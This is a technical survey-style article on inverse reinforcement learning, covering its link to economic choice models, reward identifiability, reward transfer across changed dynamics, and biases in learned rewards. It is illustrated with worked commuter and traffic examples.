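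The two models coincide if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables, centred on $Q(s,a)$ for the different actions, is also a Gumbel variable, centred on $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. The probability that a given action's variable is the largest is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. So the expected value of a state is the soft value, and the choice probabilities are those of the soft Bellman equation. Kang gives the full proof, for shocks of unit scale with mean zero and an entropy bonus of weight one. The same reward and discount factor then lead to the same policy and the same distribution over recorded paths.

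The two models therefore fit any dataset equally well, but they explain it differently. Suppose the commuter takes the back road one morning. In the economist's model, she had a good reason that the record omits, perhaps a parcel to drop off, whereas in the Boltzmann model she made a mistake. Choice data of this kind can't show which explanation is right, although the answer affects what a machine should do to help her.

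The equivalence did allow each field to borrow the other's algorithms. Rust's method searches over rewards in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation in an inner one, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. It becomes expensive quickly: a state with ten dimensions, divided into ten levels each, has ten billion cells to update. Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way around the inner loop. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives

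$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b),$$

so the observed frequencies reveal differences in action values directly. For the commuter, $\log(0.65/0.35)$ is about 0.62, which is the 0.61 from the earlier calculation up to rounding. To get from these differences to a reward, the economist fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in each state and solves a linear equation for the rest. But this needs a good model of the dynamics, which is hard to estimate when states have many dimensions.

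### What recent estimators simplify

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) build on Hotz and Miller's shortcut and try to remove the remaining heavy computation. They start from a trivial solution to the inverse problem, in which the reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the observed action probabilities. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the soft value of every state is $\log 1 = 0$. The future-value term therefore drops out of the soft Bellman equation, and the reward reproduces the behaviour exactly.

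Van der Laan and colleagues pick a more meaningful solution by requiring the rewards in each state to average to zero under weights that the analyst chooses. They show that this leaves a single linear equation to solve. Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the action from the state. It then runs a regression several times, each time predicting a quantity computed from the previous round, and returns a reward and a soft value function. The number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sample size. The algorithm doesn't have to solve an inner planning problem or train two networks adversarially, and it works with any good classifier and regression method. In their modest experiments, they used small grid worlds and gave every method the true dynamics.

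GLADIUS, an estimator that Kang developed with Yoganarasimhan and others in 2025, is meant to be similarly simple but works differently. It represents $Q$ with a neural network and minimises a loss with two parts. The first part measures how poorly $Q$ predicts the recorded actions. The second measures how far $Q$ is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation at the anchor actions, where the reward is known. Calculating the second part by plugging in the next state that actually occurred and squaring the error would give a biased result, because the squared error includes the randomness of the next state, and more data wouldn't remove the bias. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average soft value of the next state and uses it to subtract the excess. The algorithm alternates gradient steps on the two networks, then computes the reward as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted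 prediction. It needs no separate model of the dynamics. Kang's guarantee that it converges depends on technical conditions about the networks, which hold for simple linear models and for very wide networks.

These estimators make the computation easier, but the analyst must still fix part of the reward in advance. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the trivial reward $\log \pi$ is enough to compare policies in an unchanged environment, but that the exact reward is needed when the dynamics change. Their normalisation does not recover the commuter's exact reward. It requires the rewards in each state to average to zero, and she has only one action on the motorway, so it sets her reward for sitting in traffic to zero. The resulting reward fits her choices before the roadworks perfectly, but afterwards it still predicts the motorway on 65% of mornings, when her actual reward implies 33%.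 An analyst who already knew that her reward for a step in traffic is −1 could use that as the anchor and get the right answer, but could not learn it from her choice of road.

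## How much of a reward does behaviour determine?

A reward can reproduce the commuter's choices perfectly and still predict the wrong road after the roadworks, and watching her for more mornings wouldn't help. Researchers treat this limit as a problem of identifiability, the extent to which unlimited data would determine the reward.

Two of the rewards that fit the commuter's mornings contain no information about what she wants to achieve. One is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, and the other rewards only the choice of the motorway. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a zero reward fits any behaviour, and that rewarding only the demonstrator's chosen actions works whenever the demonstrator has a single best action in each state.

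### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies as it was, so an optimal demonstrator behaves exactly as before.

Moving a reward earlier or later can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a courier collects a parcel at a depot and then delivers it. One contract pays 0 on collection and 10 on delivery, and another pays 4 on collection and 6 on delivery. Without discounting, both pay 10 for the finished job, so he has reason to make the same choices under either. We therefore can't tell from the jobs he accepts which contract he has.

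Ng, Harada and Russell described the general form, potential shaping, in 1999. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state (0 for states where the process ends), and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The second contract comes from the first if holding the parcel has potential 4 and everything else has potential 0. Collection then pays $0 + 4 - 0 = 4$ and delivery pays $10 + 0 - 4 = 6$. Along any path, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent has no control over that.

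*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adds a change that matters when the dynamics involve chance. If the reward may depend on the next state, one can redistribute it among the possible next states without changing its average. The commuter's −1 for a step on the motorway could become 0 when the step gets her to the office and −5 when it leaves her stuck. She would still choose the same road, because the average is unchanged at $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -1$.

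### What optimal and noisy demonstrators reveal

Skalse and colleagues, who include Russell, prove exactly how much ambiguity remains after unlimited data. For an optimal demonstrator, a reward $R$ fits if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. $\Psi$ acts as the value function, and the observer can choose it freely. The actions she avoids can fall short by any amount. If the commuter always takes the motorway, her choices show that the back road is worse, but the difference could be 0.1 or 1,000. (The theorem assumes that she takes every optimal action some of the time. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which she would sometimes take the back road.)

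A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more, because an observer can infer from how often she makes mistakes how much reward they lose. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows $\beta$, the only remaining ambiguities in the reward are shaping and redistribution, and the same holds for the maximum causal entropy model. Rescaling the reward would now change her behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, taking the motorway on 65% of mornings implies a gap of 0.61 between the two roads, whereas doubling the rewards would raise the share to 77%. But this extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of the noise.

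Cao and colleagues make it easy to count what is missing in the causal entropy case. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its soft value function. At unit noise it is

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The trivial reward $\log \pi$ from the previous section is the case $v = 0$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined. The commuter's problem has five states and six state–action pairs, and her behaviour gives only one number, the share of mornings on which she takes the motorway.

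Comparisons can reveal more about a reward than demonstrations can. Suppose a person compares stretches of behaviour of any length, and her choices follow the exponential model that developers use for language models. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would then determine the reward of every transition possible under the dynamics. This result depends on her choices being noisy, because someone who compared returns without error would reveal which stretch is better but not by how much.

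### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if the planner finds an optimal policy under the same dynamics and discount factor as the demonstrator, because every reward that satisfies the inequality above has the same optimal policies in that environment.

Practical algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy, and an optimal demonstrator's choices don't reveal how the other policies rank. A policy that is nearly optimal under the inferred reward could therefore be terrible under the true one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. Potential shaping does this because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount.

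Changed dynamics are a bigger problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shaped reward may then stop producing optimal behaviour. Whether it does depends on the reward's form. Suppose the courier could also take a small job that pays 3, but he prefers the parcel, which pays 10. Then the depot closes, so anyone who drives there comes back without a parcel. If the inferred reward gives 4 for having the parcel, a planner can work out that the trip earns 0 and choose the small job. But a reward of the form $R(s,a)$ can't depend on what the trip achieves, so it gives 4 for driving to the depot even when the depot is closed. A planner using it would make the trip, because 4 is more than 3.

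Potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics when the shaping term uses the actual next state and the discount factor stays the same. This guarantee fails for rewards written as $R(s,a)$ when the dynamics change, because their shaping term was calculated using next states under the old dynamics.

Allowing the reward to depend on the next state solves this problem but creates a worse one by making redistribution possible. Let $x$ be the reward for a motorway step that gets the commuter to the office, and $y$ the reward for one that leaves her stuck. Every pair with $0.8x + 0.2y = -1$ fits her behaviour before the roadworks. Once the roadworks begin, a motorway step is worth $0.3x + 0.7y$ on average, which can be any number. With $x = 0$ and $y = -5$ it is −3.5, and with $x = -1.8$ and $y = 2.2$ it is +1. The second pair would make a planner seek out traffic jams. The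 next section examines such plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the old and new dynamics differ, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any expected value under the new dynamics.

An observer can rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. That assumption is wrong for a driver who doesn't mind driving but hates being stuck, unless the state description includes whether she is stuck.

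### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues go further and assume that the reward depends on the current state alone. They prove that this can determine the reward up to a constant added at every step, which doesn't change the optimal policy. If two actions lead from one state to states with different potentials, shaping changes the rewards of those actions by different amounts, which is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state. Any two states that can be reached in one step from the same state must therefore have equal potential. Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition requires that chains of such pairs connect every state to every other. The potential is then the same everywhere, and shaping adds only a constant.

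The commuter's roads don't meet this condition, since no state leads to home, and only the first half of the back road leads to the second. With the reward in the office fixed at 0, the margin between the two roads depends on three state rewards, but we can infer only the margin, 0.61, from her behaviour. A driver who minded only the second half of the back road, with a reward of about −0.76 there, would make exactly the same choices.

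The proof also assumes that taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state environment with random transitions that satisfies decomposability but leaves the reward undetermined. In place of decomposability, it proposes that the rank of $P - I$ (its number of linearly independent rows) must be one less than the number of states. Here $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

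Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always pass this test. They treat the unknown transition matrix as random, so that any state can lead directly to any other, and prove that the rank condition then holds with high probability as the number of states grows. The proof allows for some obstacles, but real environments are rarely this connected. A car, for example, can't get from one street to every other street in a single step.

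More seriously, the rank condition isn't sufficient. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each action leads to each state with probability 1/2. Then $P - I$ has rank one, as required, but the agent is indifferent between the actions under every state-only reward, so her behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The test fails because $P$ averages over actions, and the information about rewards comes from differences between actions. For a demonstrator with known noise, shaping goes undetected whenever all the actions in each state lead to the same average potential. Her behaviour therefore can't determine a state-only reward up to a constant unless constant potentials are the only ones with this property.

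### Several environments, discount factors or deadlines

An observer can also learn more by watching the same person in different conditions. Suppose the commuter learns about the roadworks and adapts, so that she takes the motorway on 33% of mornings instead of 65%. Let $R_m$ be her reward for a step on the motorway and $B$ the value of the back road once she is on it. At $\beta = 1$, the two percentages give

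$$0.9\left(\frac{R_m}{0.82} - B\right) = 0.61, \qquad 0.9\left(\frac{R_m}{0.37} - B\right) = -0.72.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $R_m = -1$, and then $B = -1.9$. These are her true values, which the observer couldn't have inferred from any amount of data from before the roadworks. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the noise and both sets of dynamics, and that her reward for a step doesn't depend on whether she gets stuck. It doesn't show how the penalty for taking the back road divides between its two halves, but a planner needs to know that only if something changes there.

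Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two demonstrators who share a reward but face different dynamics, or have different discount factors, determine it up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how this can fail. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, that reward fits both demonstrators as well as the true one. Different discount factors help because a less patient demonstrator gives more weight to immediate rewards, so comparing the two demonstrators separates immediate rewards from later ones.

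Even when two environments are different enough in principle, small errors in the data can greatly change the inferred reward. If the roadworks raised the chance of getting stuck from 20% to only 21%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share of motorway mornings would shift the inferred $R_m$ by about 3.6, compared with about 0.03 for the original roadworks.

An observer can therefore learn more by choosing the environments in which the demonstrator acts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can place the demonstrator in any environment can find a reward over $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$ using a number of environments that grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. Researchers could do this with a robot or a simple game, but nobody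 can rearrange a person's life to measure her values. For observers with a limited choice of environments, the paper also gives an algorithm that picks the ones that rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that a deadline can replace the second environment when the dynamics are deterministic, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to dynamics that involve chance. The last choice before a deadline reflects only the immediate reward and the value of the final state. Comparing it with earlier choices in the same state helps to separate immediate from future reward. The observer must know when the deadline falls and what each final state is worth, and the reward must not change over time. The agent's actions must also differ enough in where they lead, and all states must be reachable in the same number of steps. This last requirement fails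 in some simple cases, such as when an agent alternates between day states and night states. Adding $c$ to every day reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night reward then changes none of the agent's choices.

### Reusing a reward in another maze or body

Fu and colleagues tested their state-only approach using AIRL, the adversarial method from the previous section. They trained a simulated expert on a known reward and gave AIRL only the expert's demonstrations. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward under different dynamics.

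In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped version of the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state, counting all later consequences. Those consequences depend on the original transition probabilities, and after these changed, an agent trained on this reward did only slightly better than one acting at random.

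In a larger test, an agent had to pass to the left of a wall to reach a goal in a maze. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to pass on the right. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently led the agent to the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

Another test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" provided demonstrations of running forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank two of its legs. According to Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this made the affected joints about 150 times harder to move. Trained on the inferred state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied from the undamaged ant. An agent trained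 on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as much, although Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as optimal or near-optimal.

State-only rewards can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811.2. Arnob objected that AIRL needs different versions to transfer well and to imitate well, and proposed an algorithm meant to do both.

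Other researchers replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), which makes better use of data, and found that the rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to SAC's entropy bonus. If the demonstrator wasn't seeking that bonus, the inferred reward must include a correction that depends on the original environment's dynamics. They recommend inferring the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more standard algorithm, and using SAC only to plan in the new environment. They tested this on Fu and colleagues' maze and damaged ant, two harder maze transfers and an ant with legs twice as long. The combination performed well in all five tests, with results close to those from training on the true reward.

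Zhang, Zhou and Zhou recommend the same combination for a different reason. They argue that algorithms like SAC reweight old data, which adds noise to the inferred reward. But standard SAC doesn't reweight old data, so the entropy explanation seems more plausible to me.

All these tests suit state-only rewards because the goal is a place or a direction of travel. The demonstrators are also artificial agents with known objectives. A person may care about how she reaches a goal, for example whether she breaks a promise along the way. A state-only reward can't represent this unless the state includes a record of her promises.

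### When the learner doesn't know the demonstrator's dynamics

In the theorems above, the observer knows the demonstrator's dynamics. This may not be true of a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different model of car. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees only how often the demonstrator visits each state and tries to match those frequencies under its own dynamics.

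When the dynamics change, the learner may be unable to match the expert's visits. Suppose it has the commuter's visits from before the roadworks but has to drive after them. Each trip on the motorway now takes longer, so the learner would have to take it on only 29% of mornings to match her motorway visits, but on 65% to match her back-road visits. No policy can do both, because her old visits violate the new Bellman flow constraint. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a match exists and propose a version of the algorithm designed for the worst dynamics within a chosen range.

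When a match does exist, they prove a limit on how much return the learner loses compared with a learner whose demonstrator faced the same dynamics as it does:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward. Each state and action has a total absolute difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, and $d$ is the largest of these totals. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit is $90d$. A change as large as the roadworks has $d = 1$, which gives a limit of 90, although no two policies can differ in return by more than 20. To guarantee a loss below 1 when each action has two possible outcomes, the learner's probabilities would have to be within about half a percentage point of the demonstrator's.

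## Why can an inferred reward send a planner down a congested road?

An inferred reward can reproduce every choice in the data and still send a planner into a traffic jam. The Bellman flow constraint treats behaviour as steady, but it holds for any fixed policy in fixed dynamics, so the constraint itself is not the problem. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Observation* that the converse is also true, since any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies the constraint is the occupancy measure of exactly one policy.

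The errors arise when people apply the constraint, or a reward fitted using it, to roads whose travel times change. An observer may treat the consequences of a choice as part of the reward, mistake time spent on a road for a preference for it, or average over hours with different traffic. A planner may also change the traffic by giving many drivers the same advice.

The examples below use a new pair of roads and invented numbers. A driver takes either a motorway or a side road to the office, and each minute of driving has a reward of −1, with no discounting. When the driver's choices are noisy, they follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$.

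### An advantage stored as a reward

At night the motorway takes 10 minutes and the side road takes 20, so the returns are −10 and −20. An action's advantage is its return minus the best available return, which is 0 for the motorway and −10 for the side road. An observer who records these advantages as rewards can explain all the driver's choices at night. Then a jam makes the motorway take 30 minutes. The true returns are now −30 and −20, so the driver should take the side road. A planner that uses the recorded rewards still compares 0 with −10 and takes the motorway, which is now 10 minutes slower.

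Telling this planner about the jam doesn't help. If we divide the trip into minutes, the driver has a choice only at the junction. After that she can only keep driving, so every later minute has an advantage of 0. The whole penalty for the side road is applied at the junction, and the 20 extra minutes in the jam add no penalty.

The advantage is a shaped version of the true reward, but the stored numbers depend on the old dynamics, as with the courier's closed depot. Storing the plain returns, −10 and −20, as rewards for the two choices would cause the same error.

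Reward models fitted to comparisons may contain this mistake too. The usual model assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour has the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people instead judge each stretch by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per step and both stretches total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But one stretch is optimal and the other has a regret of 4, so the researchers expect people to prefer the optimal one. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that regret predicted people's actual comparisons better than total reward did.

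If people do judge this way, an algorithm that assumes they compare totals will learn an approximation of the advantage and treat it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm in the original environment. The best action in each state has reward 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking the best action. It doesn't need to look ahead, and the discount factor makes no difference. When the motorway jams, the dynamics change and the planner does need to look ahead, but the learned reward doesn't include the penalty for each minute of driving.

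The solution is to make travel time a feature of the reward, so that a planner can recalculate when the travel time changes. Suppose the reward for a trip is $-w$ per minute, plus a bonus $b$ for using the motorway. But $w$ is hard to infer. At night the motorway is better by $10w + b$, so $w = 1$ with $b = 0$ fits exactly as well as $w = 0$ with $b = 10$. In the jam, the side road's reward is higher by 10 under the first pair, while the motorway's is higher by 10 under the second. The observer therefore needs data from days when the travel times differed and the drivers knew it. The planner also needs an up-to-date estimate of the travel time, which is a separate forecasting problem.

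When features vary enough, the repair works well, at least in simulation. *Route choice on a synthetic road network*, a small test in the documentation of the Python package econirl, simulated 200 travellers moving between 25 junctions. Their reward depended on the length of each road, the amenities at the next junction and its distance from the destination. Maximum causal entropy IRL inferred weights of about 1.18, 0.51 and 1.00, close to the true values of 1, 0.5 and 1. The test then changed the transitions and solved the planning problem again with the inferred reward. The loss in true return was 0.0044, the same as before the change.

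GLADIUS, the neural estimator from Kang's lecture note, produced no reward that the test could reuse, so it kept its old policy and lost 3.37 after the change. This is weak evidence about transfer because GLADIUS had already lost 4.26 in the original network. The test also used only two simulated datasets and gave the winning method exactly the right features.

### Time on a road mistaken for a liking for it

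Suppose the motorway is jammed and takes 30 minutes, while the side road takes 20. If 10 drivers a minute enter each road, there are 300 cars on the motorway and 200 on the side road at any moment. An aerial snapshot would show 60% of the cars in the jam, even though the drivers split evenly at the junction.

An observer might use the logarithm of these frequencies as a reward. Each minute on the motorway has a reward of $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$ and each minute on the side road $\ln 0.4 \approx -0.92$, so the motorway is better by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ per minute. Over a whole trip the totals are −15.3 and −18.3, so a planner that maximises this reward chooses the congested motorway. A worse jam makes the error bigger. If the motorway took 60 minutes, it would hold 75% of the cars and its advantage over the whole trip would grow from 3.0 to 10.5.

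A planner makes the same error if it uses as its reward the log-odds from a single round of training an adversarial classifier. If the learner spent half its driving time on each road in that round, the log-odds are +0.18 for a minute in the jam and −0.22 for a minute on the side road. The gap is again $\ln 1.5$. The planner collects about +5.5 for half an hour in the jam, and would collect more in a longer jam.

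Correct dynamics remove this error. Drivers who split evenly at the junction will spend 60% of their driving time on the motorway because it is slower, whatever they think of it, so the snapshot is no evidence that they like it. An observer who uses the night-time travel times would assume that each car stays on the motorway for only 10 minutes, and so infer that three quarters of the drivers must choose it to account for 60% of the cars. In the Boltzmann model, this means a preference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ for the motorway at the junction, where the drivers actually showed none.

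Even with correct travel times, the observer can't tell why half the drivers enter a jam that delays them by 10 minutes. They may not have known about it, or they may like something else about the motorway.

Adding the time since the junction to the state also prevents the error. Each minute on each road becomes a separate state, which makes 50 states instead of two. Each contains 10 cars, or 2% of the total, so the jam no longer looks more popular. But the observer has to follow cars from the junction, because a snapshot doesn't show how long each car has been on the road. Having more states also leaves less data for each one.

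Even then, log-frequency is a poor reward. Every minute now has a reward of $\ln 0.02 \approx -3.9$, and the planner favours the side road only because that number is negative. Adding 4 to each minute's reward would make the 30-minute trip better.

### Rewards that favour longer trips

Adding a constant to the reward for every minute doesn't change which plan is best in a problem that never ends, but a trip ends when the driver arrives. If the reward is zero for every minute after arrival, a positive constant favours long trips and a negative constant favours short ones.

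Adversarial methods train a classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that a step came from the demonstrator, then convert $D$ into a reward. The conversion formula can introduce this bias. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so an agent trained on it has a reason to put off finishing.

An example with three states shows the problem. The expert moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again, and then to the goal. An ideal classifier trained on these two paths gives $D = 1/2$ for the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$, $D = 2/3$ for the step to the goal, and $D = 0$ for the step back. The corresponding rewards are about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's direct path has a return of 1.78 and the path with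 the loop has 2.44. The step back has no reward itself, but it lets the learner collect 0.69 a second time. With these rewards, the direct path would have the higher return only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that an agent may circle in the environment to collect more reward instead of completing the task, even with a perfect classifier that gives a fixed positive reward whenever the agent takes the expert's action and 0 otherwise. On the roads, a reward of +0.5 for every minute that resembles the demonstrator's driving would give 15 for 30 minutes in the jam and 10 for 20 minutes on the side road.

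Other formulas have different biases. The reward $\log D$ is always negative, so it pushes the agent to end the episode quickly, which is bad if the task is to keep a robot upright. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues observe that it is mostly negative early in training, when the classifier easily distinguishes the learner from the expert. Agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

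These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues report that a reward formula with the right sign for the task can give good results without any expert demonstrations. A high score on such a task therefore doesn't show that the algorithm has learned what the demonstrator wanted.

Comparisons between two stretches leave the same constant undetermined if the stretches always have equal length, because adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally and doesn't affect the predicted choice. The exact advantage has a maximum of 0 in every state, but the maximum of a learned approximation can differ. Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent using the approximation as a reward would avoid finishing if some loop had a positive total, and would hurry to finish if every loop had a negative total. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds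 with simulated preferences. Using the approximation as a reward changed performance in 75 runs, compared with taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. The change went in the predicted direction in 73 of those runs; in the other two, the difference was small and both approaches were close to optimal.

Researchers in both areas have proposed nearly the same fix, which is to continue the episode in an absorbing state after the task ends. Kostrikov and colleagues let the classifier learn a reward for this state from the demonstrations instead of fixing it at zero. A driver who takes the side road then collects the reward for 20 minutes of driving and 10 at the office, while a driver in the jam collects the reward for 30 minutes of driving. Because both totals cover 30 minutes, adding a constant to every minute's reward doesn't change the difference between them.

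Knox and colleagues instead add comparisons in which some stretches run past the end of the task. This moved the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this approach also turns a task with a fixed end into an endless one, and that each environment needs extra code to supply the additional states.

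### Averages over the whole day

Suppose the motorway takes 10 minutes for 22 hours of the day and 40 minutes for the other two. Its average over the day is

$$\frac{22 \times 10 + 2 \times 40}{24} = 12.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

A planner that uses this average always prefers the motorway to a 20-minute side road, even at rush hour, when that choice adds 20 minutes to the trip.

Weighting the average by trips instead of hours doesn't solve the problem, because no single travel time gives the right choice at both times of day. If half of all trips take place at rush hour, the average motorway trip takes 25 minutes. The planner then always chooses the side road and wastes 10 minutes on every trip outside rush hour.

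An observer can average behaviour in the same way. Well-informed drivers might set off evenly through the day and always take the motorway except during rush hour, when they all avoid it, so that they use it on 22 trips out of 24. An observer who assumes a stationary policy and leaves the time of day out of the state would infer a preference of $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$ for the motorway. The fitted model would predict that 92% of drivers take the motorway at rush hour, although none of them do.

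Checking the Bellman flow constraint won't reveal this mistake. Each hour's visits satisfy the constraint, so the visits pooled over the whole day also satisfy it exactly, provided that the observer averages the transition probabilities over those visits too. The pooled visits pass the check even though they describe traffic that never occurred.

A reward that is too simple can also average over traffic conditions, even when the state includes them. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, simulated drivers who choose between a short main road and a longer alternative at four levels of congestion. They compared a linear reward, which adds separate terms for the congestion level, the road and the overall distribution of traffic, with a kernel-based reward, which can also represent combinations, such as taking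 the main road in heavy traffic.

| Congestion | Simulated drivers on the main road | Linear reward | Kernel-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| Light to medium | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Medium to heavy | 45% | 58% | 45% |
| Heavy | 20% | 48% | 20% |

The linear reward favours the main road by the same amount at every level of congestion. The share of drivers it predicts will take the main road falls as traffic gets heavier only because the two roads affect future congestion differently. In heavy traffic it predicts that 48% of drivers will take the main road, when only 20% of the simulated drivers would. More data wouldn't have helped, because the researchers calculated the drivers' average behaviour exactly instead of sampling it.

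The researchers built this example to expose the weakness, and they acknowledge that the linear reward would have fit perfectly with a term for each combination of road and congestion. Their assumed traffic distribution should stay the same from one step to the next, but under their transition table the share of heavy traffic would rise from 5% to about 8%. This inconsistency doesn't affect why the linear reward fails.

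One fix is to include the time of day in the state and fit a separate policy for each period. Anahtarci and colleagues develop this approach for problems with a fixed end. They found that the usual method, maximising the probability of the recorded actions, then guarantees only that the model matches the drivers' features in total over all periods, so predicting too many motorway trips at 8 a.m. could cancel out predicting too few at noon. Their method matches the features in each period instead. It needs a separate set of reward parameters for every period, and the largest step size covered by their convergence proof shrinks as the number of periods grows, so fitting can take longer.

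A reward that varies by hour may also fail to transfer. It can fit drivers' avoidance of the motorway at 8 a.m. by giving the motorway a low reward at that hour, without accounting for traffic. If the jam later moves to 10 a.m., a planner using this reward will still avoid the motorway at 8, when it is empty, and will join the jam at 10.

Using travel time as a feature avoids this if the estimate is for the time when the driver will be on the road. An average over past traffic is easier to obtain, and Google Maps has used a version of it. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) use a travel duration predicted from historical traffic as a feature and compute the reward of each stretch of road once, in advance. Such a prediction can miss an unusual jam.

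Forecasts have drawbacks too. *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested a routing method that uses forecasts to send cars around disruptions. The method reduced congestion, but the cars drove farther in total and emitted more CO₂ than when they all kept to their original routes. The method limits the number of route changes because each unnecessary one can move congestion to another part of the network.

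### When everyone takes the advice

So far, the planner has advised one driver, whose choice hardly affects the traffic. Now suppose it advises 100. The motorway takes $10 + 0.3x$ minutes when $x$ of the 100 cars use it, and the side road always takes 25. The data come from mornings when 30 cars used the motorway and the trip took 19 minutes. A planner that treats 19 minutes as a fixed property of the motorway recommends it to everyone. If all 100 drivers follow the advice, the motorway takes 40 minutes, 15 more than the side road.

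If drivers care only about their own travel time, the traffic is in equilibrium when 50 cars use the motorway. Both roads then take 25 minutes, so nobody can save time by switching. The average trip therefore takes 25 minutes, compared with 23.2 in the original data. A driver who switches to the motorway when 30 cars are already on it saves 5.7 minutes, but adds 0.3 minutes to each of the other 30 trips, a total of 9 minutes. The lowest possible average is about 23.1 minutes, with 25 cars on the motorway. In 1952, the transport researcher John Wardrop distinguished between this kind of equilibrium and the division of traffic that minimises average travel time. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) starts from the same distinction and finds that letting more cars exchange information can increase the probability of accidents, although a well-designed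 policy for sending signals prevents this.

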